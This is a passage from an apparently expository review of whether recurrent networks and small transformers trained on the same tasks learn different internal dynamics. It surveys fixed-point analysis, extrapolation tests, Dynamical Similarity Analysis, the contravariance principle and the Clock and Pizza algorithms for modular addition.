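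The last step is to match these objects to the quantities in the task. In the three-bit flip-flop task, a network has three inputs that occasionally give a pulse of +1 or −1, and each of its three outputs must hold the sign of the last pulse on the corresponding input. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units on this task and found 26 fixed points from 600 starting states. Eight were stable, one for each combination of outputs. Another 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the remaining two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check that the network used the saddles for switching, they varied the size of one input pulse from 0 to 1. Larger pulses took the state closer to a saddle, and a large enough pulse took it past the saddle to the new memory.

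The same analysis worked for a network that had to produce a sine wave at any of 51 frequencies. For each frequency, the state followed a loop around an unstable fixed point, and the imaginary part of that point's unstable eigenvalues matched the required frequency. A third network, which had to output the average of the last two pulses, held both values on a plane of slow points. Sussillo and Barak deliberately chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on harder ones.

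### Several ways to hold a memory

*Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (Ghazizadeh and Ching, 2021) analysed 1,524 networks trained on a single memory task. Each network received two stimuli in turn and had to remember the first across a delay to answer correctly. To classify the trained networks, Ghazizadeh and Ching stopped each trial at the end of the delay and let the network run on without input.

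| Mechanism | What the state does when the network runs on | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fixed point | Stays where it is | 703 |
| Indirect fixed point | Drifts to a fixed point that does not depend on the stimulus | 534 |
| Limit cycle | Settles into a repeating loop | 182 |
| Mixed | Reaches a fixed point or a loop, depending on the stimulus | 105 |

An indirect network holds its memory while the state is still moving. Many of the eigenvalues at its fixed point have real parts near zero, so the state moves slowly along a surface from which a fixed weighted sum still recovers the memory. The memory fades if the delay lasts too long, and these networks gradually failed at delays beyond twice the trained length, whereas longer delays did not affect the networks with direct fixed points. Noise in the first stimulus soon pushed the direct networks towards the fixed point of a wrong memory,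 but the indirect networks and those with limit cycles tolerated it well.

Ghazizadeh and Ching deliberately varied the starting connections and the weights that feed the output back into the network, so the numbers in the table are not the odds that training will produce each mechanism. Widely varying feedback weights favoured direct fixed points, while only indirect fixed points and limit cycles appeared when those weights varied narrowly. They also left long stretches of each trial unconstrained during training, hoping to allow a wider range of dynamics.

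Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, looked more closely at how training conditions affect which mechanism a network learns. They began with an even simpler task, in which a network must output 0 during a delay and then 1 during a response period. They restricted the weights so that they could draw the dynamics on a plane. In some networks, the state moved slowly along a line of slow points until the delay was over, then settled at a fixed point where the output was 1. In others, the state followed a limit cycle and entered the region for output 1 at the right time. If such a network keeps running after the trial, it repeats the sequence. One network switched from a line of slow points to a limit cycle during training.

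To explain the choice, Kurtkaya and colleagues reduced each mechanism to a model with one trainable number, r. For the slow points, the model is ẋ = x² + r with x = 0 at the start, so that

x(t) = √r tan(√r t).

This goes to infinity at t = π/(2√r), when the output switches on, so a delay of T requires r = π²/(4T²). The limit-cycle model is x(t) = sin(2πrt), with the output on whenever x is negative, so a delay of T requires r = 1/(2T). In both models, the error has a sharp kink at the correct r. If the learning rate, which scales each adjustment in training, is too large, one step from that point can make r so small that the output never switches on during the trial. Small changes in r then have no effect on the error, so training stops.

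For a response period as long as the delay, the largest safe learning rates are

3π⁴/(32T⁴) for slow points and 1/(24T²) for the limit cycle,

with T measured in units of the network's time constant. The two are equal at T ≈ 15. At T = 50, the limit cycle tolerates a learning rate about 11 times as high. Long delays and high learning rates should therefore favour limit cycles.

Kurtkaya and colleagues then trained more than 35,000 networks, without the restriction on the weights, on a version with two cues and two responses. As the models predicted, longer delays produced more limit cycles, and slow points appeared mainly at short delays. The slow-point solutions disappeared after a small change to the task, which required the networks to return their outputs to zero after responding. A network that comes to rest with its output on fails this version, but one that is already moving round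 a loop needs only the right timing to succeed.

The networks in these two studies differed in their settings as well as their seeds. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks that differed only in their seeds. An input pulse selected one of four frequency bands between 4 and 50 Hz, and the network's output, the average activity of its 100 units, had to oscillate in that band. The training error depended only on the share of the output's power in the correct band.

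The networks switched rhythm in three ways. A different group of units could take over the oscillation, or the network's average activity could shift and bring its state near another fixed point. The units could also keep oscillating but change their timing relative to one another, so that some frequencies cancelled out in the average. Yamaguti and Nakamura examined the shift in average activity in one network that used largely the same units for the two fastest rhythms. The fixed point for the slower rhythm had an unstable oscillation at 27.7 Hz, and the fixed point for the faster rhythm had one at 34.4 Hz, each within the band required for that rhythm.

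The correlation between the units' contributions to the two fastest rhythms ranged from 0.46 to 0.92 across seeds, so the rhythms shared units much more in some networks than in others. But the three ways of switching occurred together within single networks, so the runs differed in the mixture rather than falling into separate classes. The runs also shared some features. For example, holding the fastest-reacting tenth of the units at their average activity typically removed both fast rhythms almost completely.

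### The case for a shared solution

The largest study on the other side is Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues' *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019). They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit flip-flop, the sine wave, and a task in which the network adds up whichever of two noisy inputs a cue indicates and ignores the other. The networks covered four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights, with 30 seeds for each combination. Three of the architectures had gates, which control how much of the old state a network keeps at each step.

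Maheswaranathan and colleagues first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by giving two networks the same inputs and measuring how well a linear transformation could align their responses. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function. In the adding task, trained and untrained networks with the activation function max(0, z) were on average more similar to each other than to tanh networks, so this measure reflected the type of unit more than whether the network could do the task. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* also reports that tanh networks represent tasks differently from networks with two other activation functions, and that the difference exists before training and grows during it.

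The fixed points were much more alike. For the flip-flop task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues represented each network as a graph with one node for each fixed point. They nudged the state away from each point 100 times and recorded where it ended up to estimate the probability of moving from one node to another. These graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions. In the sine task, the networks had one fixed point for each frequency, with a single unstable oscillation around it. In the adding task, they stored the running total along a line of approximate fixed points.

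This is good evidence that many differences between networks are superficial, but it has limits. The graph comparison requires equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded the networks with a different number, less than 10% of the total. These probably included some of the networks most likely to have a different mechanism. In the adding task, the arrangement of fixed points still clustered by activation function. The plain networks also stored the total along one direction, while the gated ones spread it over many. Maheswaranathan and colleagues regard this as essentially the same strategy, which is reasonable as a description of how a network adds, but less so as a description of how many quantities it maintains.

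Smaller studies report mixed results. *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks* (Jarne and Laje, 2019) reports that different networks of about 50 units, trained on timing tasks, logical operations and a one-bit flip-flop, can solve the same task with different dynamics. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) reports that networks trained on many tasks at once consistently had fixed points that persisted when the input changed and often served several tasks, but the configuration of those points varied across contexts.

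Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, offer an explanation for the agreement Maheswaranathan and colleagues found. They trained 40 networks on each of three tasks, with ten seeds for each of four initial weight scales. The tasks were the flip-flop, the adding task and one in which the network had to remember an angle for an unpredictable time and then report it. On each task, ordinary training produced the same simple solution every time: a cube of stable fixed points for the flip-flop, lines for the running total in the adding task and a ring for the angle.

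Qian and Pehlevan then trained further networks with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one. Training minimised L + λS, where L is the error on the task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and S measures how well a linear transformation of the new network's activity predicts the ordinary network's activity. Before computing S, they removed the part of the activity that drives the output, because that part must match in any two networks that solve the task.

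The penalty led to networks that stored information in oscillations rather than in constant activity. One flip-flop network had no stable fixed points for any of the eight memories. Another had unstable fixed points at the corners of the cube. In the angle task, the direction that represented the remembered angle rotated during the delay, but the network could still recover the angle at the end.

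The tasks therefore permit dynamics that ordinary training did not find in any of the 40 networks, though these alternatives may not perform as well. The outputs of the alternative flip-flop networks had slight but visible errors, and the ordinary networks usually did better under the training conditions. On the angle task, an alternative network did better than the ordinary ones when noise was strong and the memory period was long, but it did much worse when that period was short. Qian and Pehlevan obtained only two alternatives for each task, so their results show that other solutions exist but not how many there are.

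Where ordinary training is this predictable, a researcher who knows a network's task and training method can guess its mechanism before testing it. The network's outputs on the training task add little to that guess, because a network that oscillates can produce almost the same outputs.

### When different fixed points make little difference

A count of fixed points can also exaggerate the differences between networks. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, study systems that store a continuous quantity on a line or ring of fixed points. Almost any change to the weights destroys such a structure. Their simplest example has two units that inhibit each other:

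ẋ₁ = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − wx₂), ẋ₂ = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − wx₁).

When w = 1, every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and no negative activity is a fixed point, so the difference d = x₁ − x₂ can store any number from −1 to 1. While both units are active, subtracting the second equation from the first gives ḋ = (w − 1)d, so the stored value slowly shrinks if w is slightly below 1 and grows if w is slightly above 1. The table shows how a stored value of 0.5 changes over time for three values of w.

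| w | Fixed points | d after 1 time unit | d after 10 | d after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | One stable point | 0.495 | 0.452 | 0.000 |
| 1 | A continuous line | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.01 | Two stable points and a saddle | 0.505 | 0.553 | 1.000 |

Classifying these systems by their fixed points would give three different mechanisms, but all of the systems hold the number to within 1% over a trial of one time unit.

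Ságodi and colleagues explain this with a theorem about smooth systems. If a bounded line or ring of fixed points strongly attracts nearby states, a line or ring of the same shape survives close by after any small enough change to the system. It still attracts nearby states, and the state moves along it only slowly. In a six-unit model of a fruit fly's sense of direction, random changes to the weights left between 2 and 12 fixed points on the ring. In another model, a limit cycle could replace the fixed points. Ságodi and colleagues also found such approximate lines and rings in networks trained on memory tasks.

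Some of the networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded may therefore have differed from the rest only in dynamics too slow to matter. The limit cycles in Kurtkaya and colleagues' model are fast enough to matter, because the state goes halfway round the loop during the delay and this motion is part of how the network measures time. A useful description of a mechanism therefore has to include the speed of the motion as well as the number and type of fixed points.

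### How tightly the output constrains the dynamics

Networks can differ internally because the output depends on only part of the state. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, relate the size of this freedom to the output weights. If w is the vector of output weights and x is the state, the output is

z = w·x = ρ‖w‖‖x‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and ρ, the cosine of the angle between w and x, measures how closely they line up. The task fixes z. The activity ‖x‖ cannot be very small, because the dynamics would then be unstable. If ‖w‖ is large, ρ therefore has to be small. For example, suppose that z must be 1 and ‖x‖ is 10. Output weights of length 0.2 require ρ = 0.5, so a large part of the activity must point in the output direction. Output weights of length 10 require ρ = 0.01, so nearly all the activity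 can do something else.

Schuessler and colleagues call a network's dynamics aligned when the output follows the directions in which activity varies most, and oblique when the output is largely unrelated to those directions. They trained networks to produce two outputs that trace a circle, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on a cue. In networks with small output weights, the two main directions of activity were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly, and the state rotated in opposite directions for the two cues. In networks with large output weights, the two main directions accounted for only 0.5% of the variation in the output, and a good reconstruction required eight. The state in the two main directions also rotated the same way for both cues, although the outputs rotated in opposite ways.

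Three aligned networks with different starting weights had very similar dynamics apart from an overall rotation of the activity, while three oblique networks visibly differed. Across five tasks, pairs of oblique networks were less alike than pairs of aligned ones. However, the comparison used only five networks per condition, and the measured distance can be misleading. It was largest for oblique networks on the flip-flop task, yet Schuessler and colleagues saw no qualitative difference between those networks, only noisier activity. Networks trained under loose constraints can learn different dynamics, but they don't always do so.

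Standard software starts networks with large output weights, and in these experiments such networks still had larger output weights after training than networks that started with small ones. The default settings are therefore likely to produce oblique dynamics if training includes noise. Without noise, training with large output weights can lead to unstable solutions that are neither aligned nor oblique.

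### Which tasks leave room for several solutions

In the flip-flop task, pulses arrive at random and the outputs must be correct at every step, so a network has to be able to hold each memory for any length of time. Stable fixed points are a simple way to do this, and ordinary training nearly always produces them. The tasks of Ghazizadeh and Ching and of Kurtkaya and colleagues constrain the network less. It needs to preserve a memory only until the response, and what happens after the trial often isn't scored, so a state that slowly drifts or goes round a loop is good enough. Yamaguti and Nakamura's task constrains the output even less, since any waveform with its power in the right band is acceptable.

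Qian and Pehlevan acknowledge that timing tasks such as the one Turner and colleagues used also tend to produce varied solutions under ordinary training. They suggest that their own results may hold only for simple tasks that a network can solve by settling into a stable state.

Most of these comparisons are between studies that also differed in architecture, training method and how they classified solutions, so the pattern is only suggestive. The clearest exception is the extra period after the response, because Kurtkaya and colleagues changed only the task. In the simplest version of their experiment, adding a period of 30 milliseconds made limit cycles much more common. A requirement added during training can therefore change which mechanism a network learns. Training networks without this period and then observing their outputs during it would instead be a behavioural test of the mechanism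 they had already learned.

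## Do differences in dynamics show up outside the training range?

Two networks that perform a task equally well but with different dynamics may give different outputs on unfamiliar trials. Researchers can look for such differences with extrapolation tests, which use inputs outside the training range. Turner and colleagues ran these tests on networks whose internal states they could also inspect, so they could compare differences in output with differences in dynamics.

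### Three ways to reach a target

They began with a network of two units that receives no input. Unlike the linear network described earlier, it runs in continuous time and includes tanh:

ẋ = −x + W tanh(x), x(0) = (1, 0).

The target state at time 10 is (0, 1), and the error is half the squared distance from that target. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 of these networks, each starting from a W whose four entries were drawn at random between −1.5 and 1.5.

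In some of the trained networks, the state settles at a stable fixed point near the target. In others, it joins a limit cycle that passes close to the target. In still others, activity grows for a while, passes through the target at time 10 and then decays to zero. One can construct a fixed-point solution by hand by giving W the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1.313). The first unit then decays as e^(−t) while pushing the second unit upwards. The second unit comes to rest at x₂ = 1, where x₂ = 1.313 tanh(x₂). The state is within 0.01 of the target at time 10 and stays there.

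Running the networks for longer separates the three types. The first stays near (0, 1), the second keeps moving around its limit cycle, and the third approaches (0, 0). The second could be near the target again at a single later reading, so the tester needs readings at several times.

The weights of the solutions lie almost on a plane in the four-dimensional weight space. A plane through three examples, one of each type of dynamics, accounts for 94% of the variation among all the solutions, and the best possible plane accounts for 95%. Some solutions form a continuous band on this plane, while others lie on separate islands. A boundary between types of dynamics crosses the band, so a small change in the weights can change the type without raising the error. Two networks just either side of the boundary count as different mechanisms, but a tester may have to run them for a very long time to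 tell them apart, because the state at any fixed time varies continuously with the weights.

The dynamics also depend on the activation function. When Turner and colleagues replaced tanh with max(0, z), no network learned a limit cycle, but in some networks activity grew without bound after passing the target.

### Reproducing an interval

The larger experiments trained 400 networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three tasks from neuroscience. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting weights. In interval reproduction, the timing task described at the start, the network receives a "Ready" pulse and then a "Set" pulse 20 to 50 steps later, and must wait the same number of steps before producing its "Go" pulse. Each trial lasted 200 steps, so the network had at least 70 steps after the Go pulse to return to rest.

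The network has to time two intervals, from Ready to Set and from Set to Go. Turner and colleagues plotted activity along its two main directions and found networks that time these intervals differently. In one network, the Ready pulse starts the state along a path that leads to the output, and the Set pulse moves it to another point on the same path, from which it reaches the output at the right time. In another network, the path between Ready and Set is almost circular, and the Set pulse sends the state to a separate region.

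Both networks are accurate on the trained intervals but behave differently on longer ones. If the Set pulse comes late, the network with the shared path gives its Go pulse before that pulse arrives, always at the same time after Ready. In the other network, the nearly circular path leads into a limit cycle, so the state keeps circling until the Set pulse arrives.

A simplified version shows how these mechanisms affect the outputs. Suppose the shared path takes 60 steps from Ready to Go. A Set pulse after t steps must then move the state to the point t steps before Go. If the limit cycle takes 70 steps, the state is the same after t + 70 steps as after t, so it responds to the Set pulse in the same way.

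| Interval from Ready to Set | Shared path of 60 steps | Loop of 70 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Go 30 steps after Set | Go 30 steps after Set |
| 50 | Go 50 steps after Set | Go 50 steps after Set |
| 100 | Go 60 steps after Ready, before Set | Go 30 steps after Set |
| 120 | Go 60 steps after Ready, before Set | Go 50 steps after Set |

An extrapolation test easily separates these two, but identifying the mechanism from the outputs is harder. An early Go pulse indicates that the path from Ready leads to the output without the Set pulse, but not that the Set pulse returns the state to the same path. A network with two separate paths would produce the same error if the first also ended at the output. Turner and colleagues knew that the path was shared because they had looked at the internal activity.

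Extrapolation also revealed behaviour that was not apparent in the plots of activity on the training trials. For example, a Set pulse that arrived after the Go pulse could produce a second output.

### Sorting the networks into types

To compare all 400 networks, Turner and colleagues wrote a program that reduces each network's dynamics to a small graph. It runs the network without input until the state repeats or almost stops moving, then applies a task input at the appropriate points along that path and follows the result. The program merges paths that converge. It tests for convergence by dividing the distance between two states by their average speed, so slow-moving states must be closer together to count as the same.

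The program then simplifies the result until each node stands for a region of states that have the same output and the same past and future responses to inputs. Each arrow represents either an input or the network's own motion. A limit cycle, for example, can appear as an arrow from a node back to itself. For interval reproduction, the four most common graphs covered 93% of the networks.

These types partly describe behaviour. If two states have the same output and respond in the same way to every later input, no behavioural test can distinguish them. Computer scientists use the same criterion to decide that two states of a finite-state machine are equivalent. A graph that merges such states resembles a summary of what the network would output over very long trials, so it is unsurprising that networks with different graphs extrapolate differently. The match between graphs and extrapolation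 is therefore weak evidence that outputs reveal mechanism.

The program needs access to the internal states and merges paths according to the distance between them, so the graph isn't purely behavioural. But the graph leaves out much of what a description of the mechanism would include. It doesn't record how long the state takes to get from one node to the next, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how a network reproduces an interval. It also covers only inputs consistent with the task, with one Ready and one Set pulse per trial, so two networks that respond differently to a second Ready pulse could have the same graph.

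Better evidence comes from a classifier that predicted each network's graph from its activity on training trials alone. Its features included the curvature of the path from Ready to Set, the speed at the end of the path and the angle between the paths before and after Set. Turner and colleagues trained it on 90% of the networks and tested it on the rest, repeating this 50 times. It did better than chance on all three tasks. On the two tasks other than interval reproduction, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 and 0.45. Differences in activity on training trials therefore partly predict behaviour on unfamiliar trials.

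For interval reproduction, the classifier often confused the two most common types, which have similar dynamics during the trained intervals and differ only after the Go pulse. An extrapolation test can distinguish them, but the difference it detects is in dynamics that the network may never use when performing the task.

Gated networks shared some types with plain networks and had some of their own. The most common type among networks with one kind of gated unit did not occur in any of the 400 plain networks. Other types occurred in all three architectures tested, so knowing how a network extrapolates doesn't necessarily tell us what equations its units follow.

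### Where outputs are a poor guide

In delayed discrimination, the network receives two pulses of different heights, separated by a variable delay, and must report which was higher. Some networks remembered the first pulse as a nearly stationary state and others as a limit cycle. Within the training range, the networks with limit cycles answered correctly wherever in the cycle the second pulse arrived, and their outputs showed no sign of oscillation. With higher pulses and longer delays than in training, the output of a network with limit cycles began to oscillate. The networks were more varied on this task, and the eight most common graphs covered only 69% of them.

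The result was less clear for interval discrimination, in which the network must compare the time from the start of the trial to a first pulse with the time from that pulse to a second. Four graphs covered 88% of the networks. As in interval reproduction, one network used a single path for both periods, while another used separate paths and also oscillated. Their outputs on longer intervals differed strikingly, but Turner and colleagues could not clearly relate the differences to the paths. A tester could therefore tell from the outputs that two of these networks were different, but not how.

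Turner and colleagues trained networks on context-dependent integration, the adding task for which Maheswaranathan and colleagues had found a shared solution. All of these networks also stored the total along an approximate line of fixed points. Turner and colleagues tested them with five unfamiliar input patterns, each adding up to zero, and measured how far the final output was from zero. The errors varied considerably, even among networks with very low training error. Longer training reduced this variation, but it remained much larger than the variation in training error.

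They then compared these errors with five internal measures, including how many directions the activity occupied and how well the input weights lined up with the line of fixed points. They found no significant correlations, though other internal measures might have predicted the errors. The results still show that networks with the same general mechanism can respond quite differently to unfamiliar inputs.

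Small imperfections can make networks with the same mechanism extrapolate very differently, so a large difference in extrapolation does not always indicate a difference in mechanism. Suppose one network keeps 0.999 of its running total at every step and another keeps 0.9999. If each receives an input of +1 and then −1 a hundred steps later, the first ends at −0.095 and the second at −0.010, instead of 0. Their squared errors differ by a factor of about 90, although both networks add up their inputs in the same way.

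### Measuring how much networks vary

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured how much networks differ and what makes them more or less alike, whereas Turner and colleagues sorted networks into types. They trained 3,400 networks in groups of 50, and the networks within each group differed only in their seeds. The tasks were the flip-flop, delayed discrimination, generating sine waves, and path integration, in which a network tracks its position from its speed and direction. All the networks in a group were trained to a similar error, and Huang and colleagues then measured how much they varied at three levels.

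To measure behaviour, they doubled the delay in delayed discrimination and the length of the whole trial in the other tasks. They calculated each network's mean squared error on these longer trials, then took the standard deviation of the errors across the group.

To compare weights, they measured the distance between two networks' recurrent weight matrices after renumbering the units to make the matrices as similar as possible. This allows for reordered units but not for reversed signs, although neither changes how a tanh network works. For example, if a two-unit network's W has rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.4), reversing the sign of the second unit makes the 0.3 and the 0.2 negative. The new network works in exactly the same way as the original, but their matrices are 0.72 apart, with or without renumbering.

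For dynamics, they used Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), a method that Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, had introduced to compare how states change over time. It has three steps:

1. Combine the network's state at each moment with its states at several earlier moments into one long list of numbers.
2. Find the matrix A that best predicts the next list from the current one. Nonlinear motion often looks nearly linear when described by enough numbers.
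3. Compare the matrices of two networks by calculating

d = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖,

where C is any rotation or reflection and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The two linear networks described earlier, one with separate units and one with coupled units, illustrate the last step. If we compare their recurrent matrices directly, the distance is zero, because a rotation by 45 degrees turns one matrix into the other.

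Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 flip-flop networks. The networks grouped by architecture when compared by the shape of their activity, but were all nearly the same under DSA. They also built three systems with indistinguishable average paths but different dynamics: one had two stable states, one had a line of fixed points, and one had a single fixed point. DSA separated these almost perfectly. When they gradually changed a ring of stable states into a line, the DSA distance changed sharply near the point where the ring broke.

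DSA is less reliable outside such cases. In dynamical systems theory, two systems are conjugate if some relabelling of states turns every step of one into the corresponding step of the other. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, show that the rotations and reflections DSA allows don't match these relabellings. They took a family of simple equations, stretched the state variable unevenly to produce exactly conjugate copies, and found that DSA did not recognise the copies as equivalent. They also describe different systems that DSA cannot distinguish. The DSA distance between two networks, whether small or large, therefore doesn't prove whether their dynamics are the same.

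DSA also ignores inputs. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) points out that two similar systems may look different if different inputs drive them, and offers a version that estimates the effects of the inputs separately. This problem matters less when comparing networks within one of the groups of 50, since all 50 performed the same task, than when comparing a simple version of a task with one that has more input channels.

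### When dynamics converge but behaviour does not

Huang and colleagues varied task difficulty, the strength of feature learning, network size, and penalties that favour simpler weights. The table shows how increasing each affected the differences among networks in a group.

| Increase in | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Spread of errors on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Smaller | Larger | Smaller |
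| Feature learning | Smaller | Larger | Larger |
| Network size | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Penalties on weights | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |

The second row is the most important one for behavioural tests. A network can sometimes perform a task using the patterns of activity that its random starting weights already provide, in which case the weights hardly change in training. This is called lazy learning. In feature learning, training reshapes the internal activity to suit the task. Huang and colleagues controlled the degree of feature learning by dividing the network's output by a number γ and multiplying the learning rate by γ. The larger γ is, the more the internal activity has to change to produce an output of the required size.

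Networks with stronger feature learning had more similar dynamics on the training trials, but their errors on longer trials varied more from network to network. Variation in extrapolation is therefore not a reliable sign of variation in dynamics. On three of the tasks, the average error on longer trials also rose, and Huang and colleagues suggest that these networks had fitted the training trials too closely. They leave open how dynamics relate to behaviour.

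Some of the mismatch may come from the measure of behaviour, the standard deviation of errors, which grows with the size of the errors. Two networks with errors of 0.1 and 0.3 have ten times the spread of two with errors of 0.01 and 0.03, though in both pairs one error is three times the other. Since the average error also rose with feature learning, the larger spread doesn't necessarily mean the networks failed in more varied ways.

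The measure also discards the pattern of responses. Suppose that after a doubled delay, one network always reports that the first pulse was higher and another always reports that the second was. If each answer is correct on half the trials, the two networks have the same mean squared error and the spread is zero, even though they disagree on every trial. Turner and colleagues' plots would show the difference because they record what each network outputs for each input. The results of Huang and colleagues are therefore evidence against using the spread of errors as a sign of varied dynamics, but much weaker evidence about tests that compare responses trial by trial.

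The table also compares group averages. A behavioural test can identify mechanisms only if pairs of networks with more different dynamics also give more different outputs, and group averages can't show this. For example, larger networks could vary less at all three levels even if a particular network's dynamics were unrelated to its errors.

Most of the trends held in further checks. Networks trained to predict a chaotic system followed the same pattern for dynamics and weights, and so did gated networks in a smaller test of task difficulty. The effect of size was less robust. To isolate it, Huang and colleagues had scaled the networks so that larger ones did not learn more lazily. Under standard training, the widest flip-flop networks learned more lazily, and their dynamics became more varied rather than less.

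### Do harder tasks leave fewer solutions?

The first row of the table bears on the contravariance principle, an idea from neuroscience that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has and the more alike any two of them are likely to be. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, use it to argue that an artificial network that performs a hard task well may resemble a brain that performs the same task. In their example, far fewer different networks could sort photographs into 1,000 categories than could tell two simple shapes apart on a plain background.

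Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. A therefore cannot have more solutions than B, and they call this principle a tautology. But the remaining solutions are not necessarily more alike. Suppose a single number describes each solution, and an easy task has solutions at 0, 4, 5, 6 and 10. If a harder task rules out the three in the middle, the average distance between two solutions rises from 4.4 to 10. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether harder tasks make networks more similar.

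The experiments of Huang and colleagues fit this definition fairly well. They made tasks harder mainly by adding channels, and a network that can store three bits can also store one if we ignore the other two channels. They also lengthened the delay in delayed discrimination, or required the network to output the size of the difference as well as its sign. All these changes made the dynamics more alike and the errors on longer trials less varied.

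Huang and colleagues conclude that their findings validate the principle. Their results for dynamics support it, though the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. To find out how much of the DSA distance was noise, they split each network's activity into two halves and compared them. The distances between halves were about a tenth of those between different networks, so the differences between networks were real. But on path integration, the distances between halves fell from 0.023–0.037 on the easier version to 0.010–0.018 on the harder one, and they also fell on the other tasks between the easiest and hardest versions. Part of the apparent convergence may therefore come from a change in the scale of the measure.

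The networks' weights showed the opposite trend, moving further apart as the tasks became harder. Cao and Yamins describe the dispersion of solutions in terms of the possible parameter settings, so this result counts against the expectation that solutions will be closer together in weight space. It doesn't contradict the tautology, since fewer solutions can be further apart. This evidence is also imperfect, because harder tasks made the weights change more during training. If the weights became larger overall, the distances between them would grow even if their relative arrangement stayed the same.

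Huang and colleagues found that larger networks were more alike, although Cao and Yamins suggest that a network just large enough for its task should be the most constrained. A larger network has more possible solutions, so the number of solutions can't explain why larger networks were more alike. Training may instead lead them to the same kind of solution more consistently. In Qian and Pehlevan's experiments, ordinary training also kept producing one solution to a task that allowed others.

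In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove theorems that formalise part of the principle for layered feed-forward networks. They measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of units in a given layer whose nonlinearity a network must use to reach a required accuracy. Suppose that two networks reach this accuracy, and that a linear map plus a constant converts the activity of one into that of the other, both in this layer and in the next. Then, under certain technical conditions, at least m of the layer's units in one network must match individual units in the other, up to scaling. The reason is similar to the one behind Albertini and Sontag's theorem: each unit's nonlinearity affects the next layer in a way that mixing the units would change.

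A second group of theorems extends such matches backwards from the final layer, provided that the networks are close to the smallest that can perform the task. The recurrent networks in the experiments above don't meet the theorems' assumptions, and many probably had more units than they needed. Huang and colleagues used 128 units in most of their networks. Even in a feed-forward layer of that size, the theorems would guarantee a match for only 8% of the units if the task needed just 10 of them.

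## Can networks agree on every input and still compute differently?

Extrapolation tests work because training leaves many possible inputs untried. But some tasks have so few inputs that a tester can try them all. One is addition modulo 59, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and subtracting 59 if the result is 59 or more. For example, 20 + 45 = 65, so the answer is 6. There are only 59² = 3,481 pairs, and all networks that get every pair right give the same answer to every possible input. The uniqueness theorem for tanh networks doesn't apply to this task, because it requires inputs that vary continuously.

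Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on 80% of the pairs and kept the networks that also answered the other 20% correctly. Each network computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 59 possible answers and chooses the answer with the highest. The researchers examined two networks in detail. Model A has constant attention, which adds up information from the two numbers. Model B has ordinary attention, so the inputs affect how strongly it combines information from the two numbers.

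### The Clock algorithm

Both networks represent each number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers go round the circle once in steps of 6.1 degrees, like the hours on a 59-hour clock.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm in a network like Model B. It adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

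cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then compares the resulting point with the point for each possible answer c:

logit(c) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c)).

This value is 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for every other answer. For 20 + 45 with k = 1, the angles are 122.0 and 274.6 degrees. They add up to 396.6 degrees, which is the same direction as 36.6 degrees, the angle for 6. Removing the full turn of 360 degrees is equivalent to subtracting 59 from 65.

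The Clock algorithm needs a way to multiply one input by another. Ordinary attention provides one, but constant attention does not.

### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues found that Model A averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

The first factor sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre, and the second is a direction that depends only on the sum. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. To find the answer, the network has to identify that line. The points closest to each line form two opposite slices of the disc, hence the name.

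Because the midpoint can lie on either side of the centre, the network must treat opposite points alike. It can do this with absolute values, which units that output max(0, z) can compute in pairs, as |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z). The approximation

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

which is never off by more than 0.17, then doubles the angle from w(a+b)/2 to w(a+b). Comparing the result with each possible answer gives

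logit(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

For 20 and 45, the midpoint lies 0.24 from the centre at an angle of 198.3 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 396.6 degrees, so the answer is again 6.

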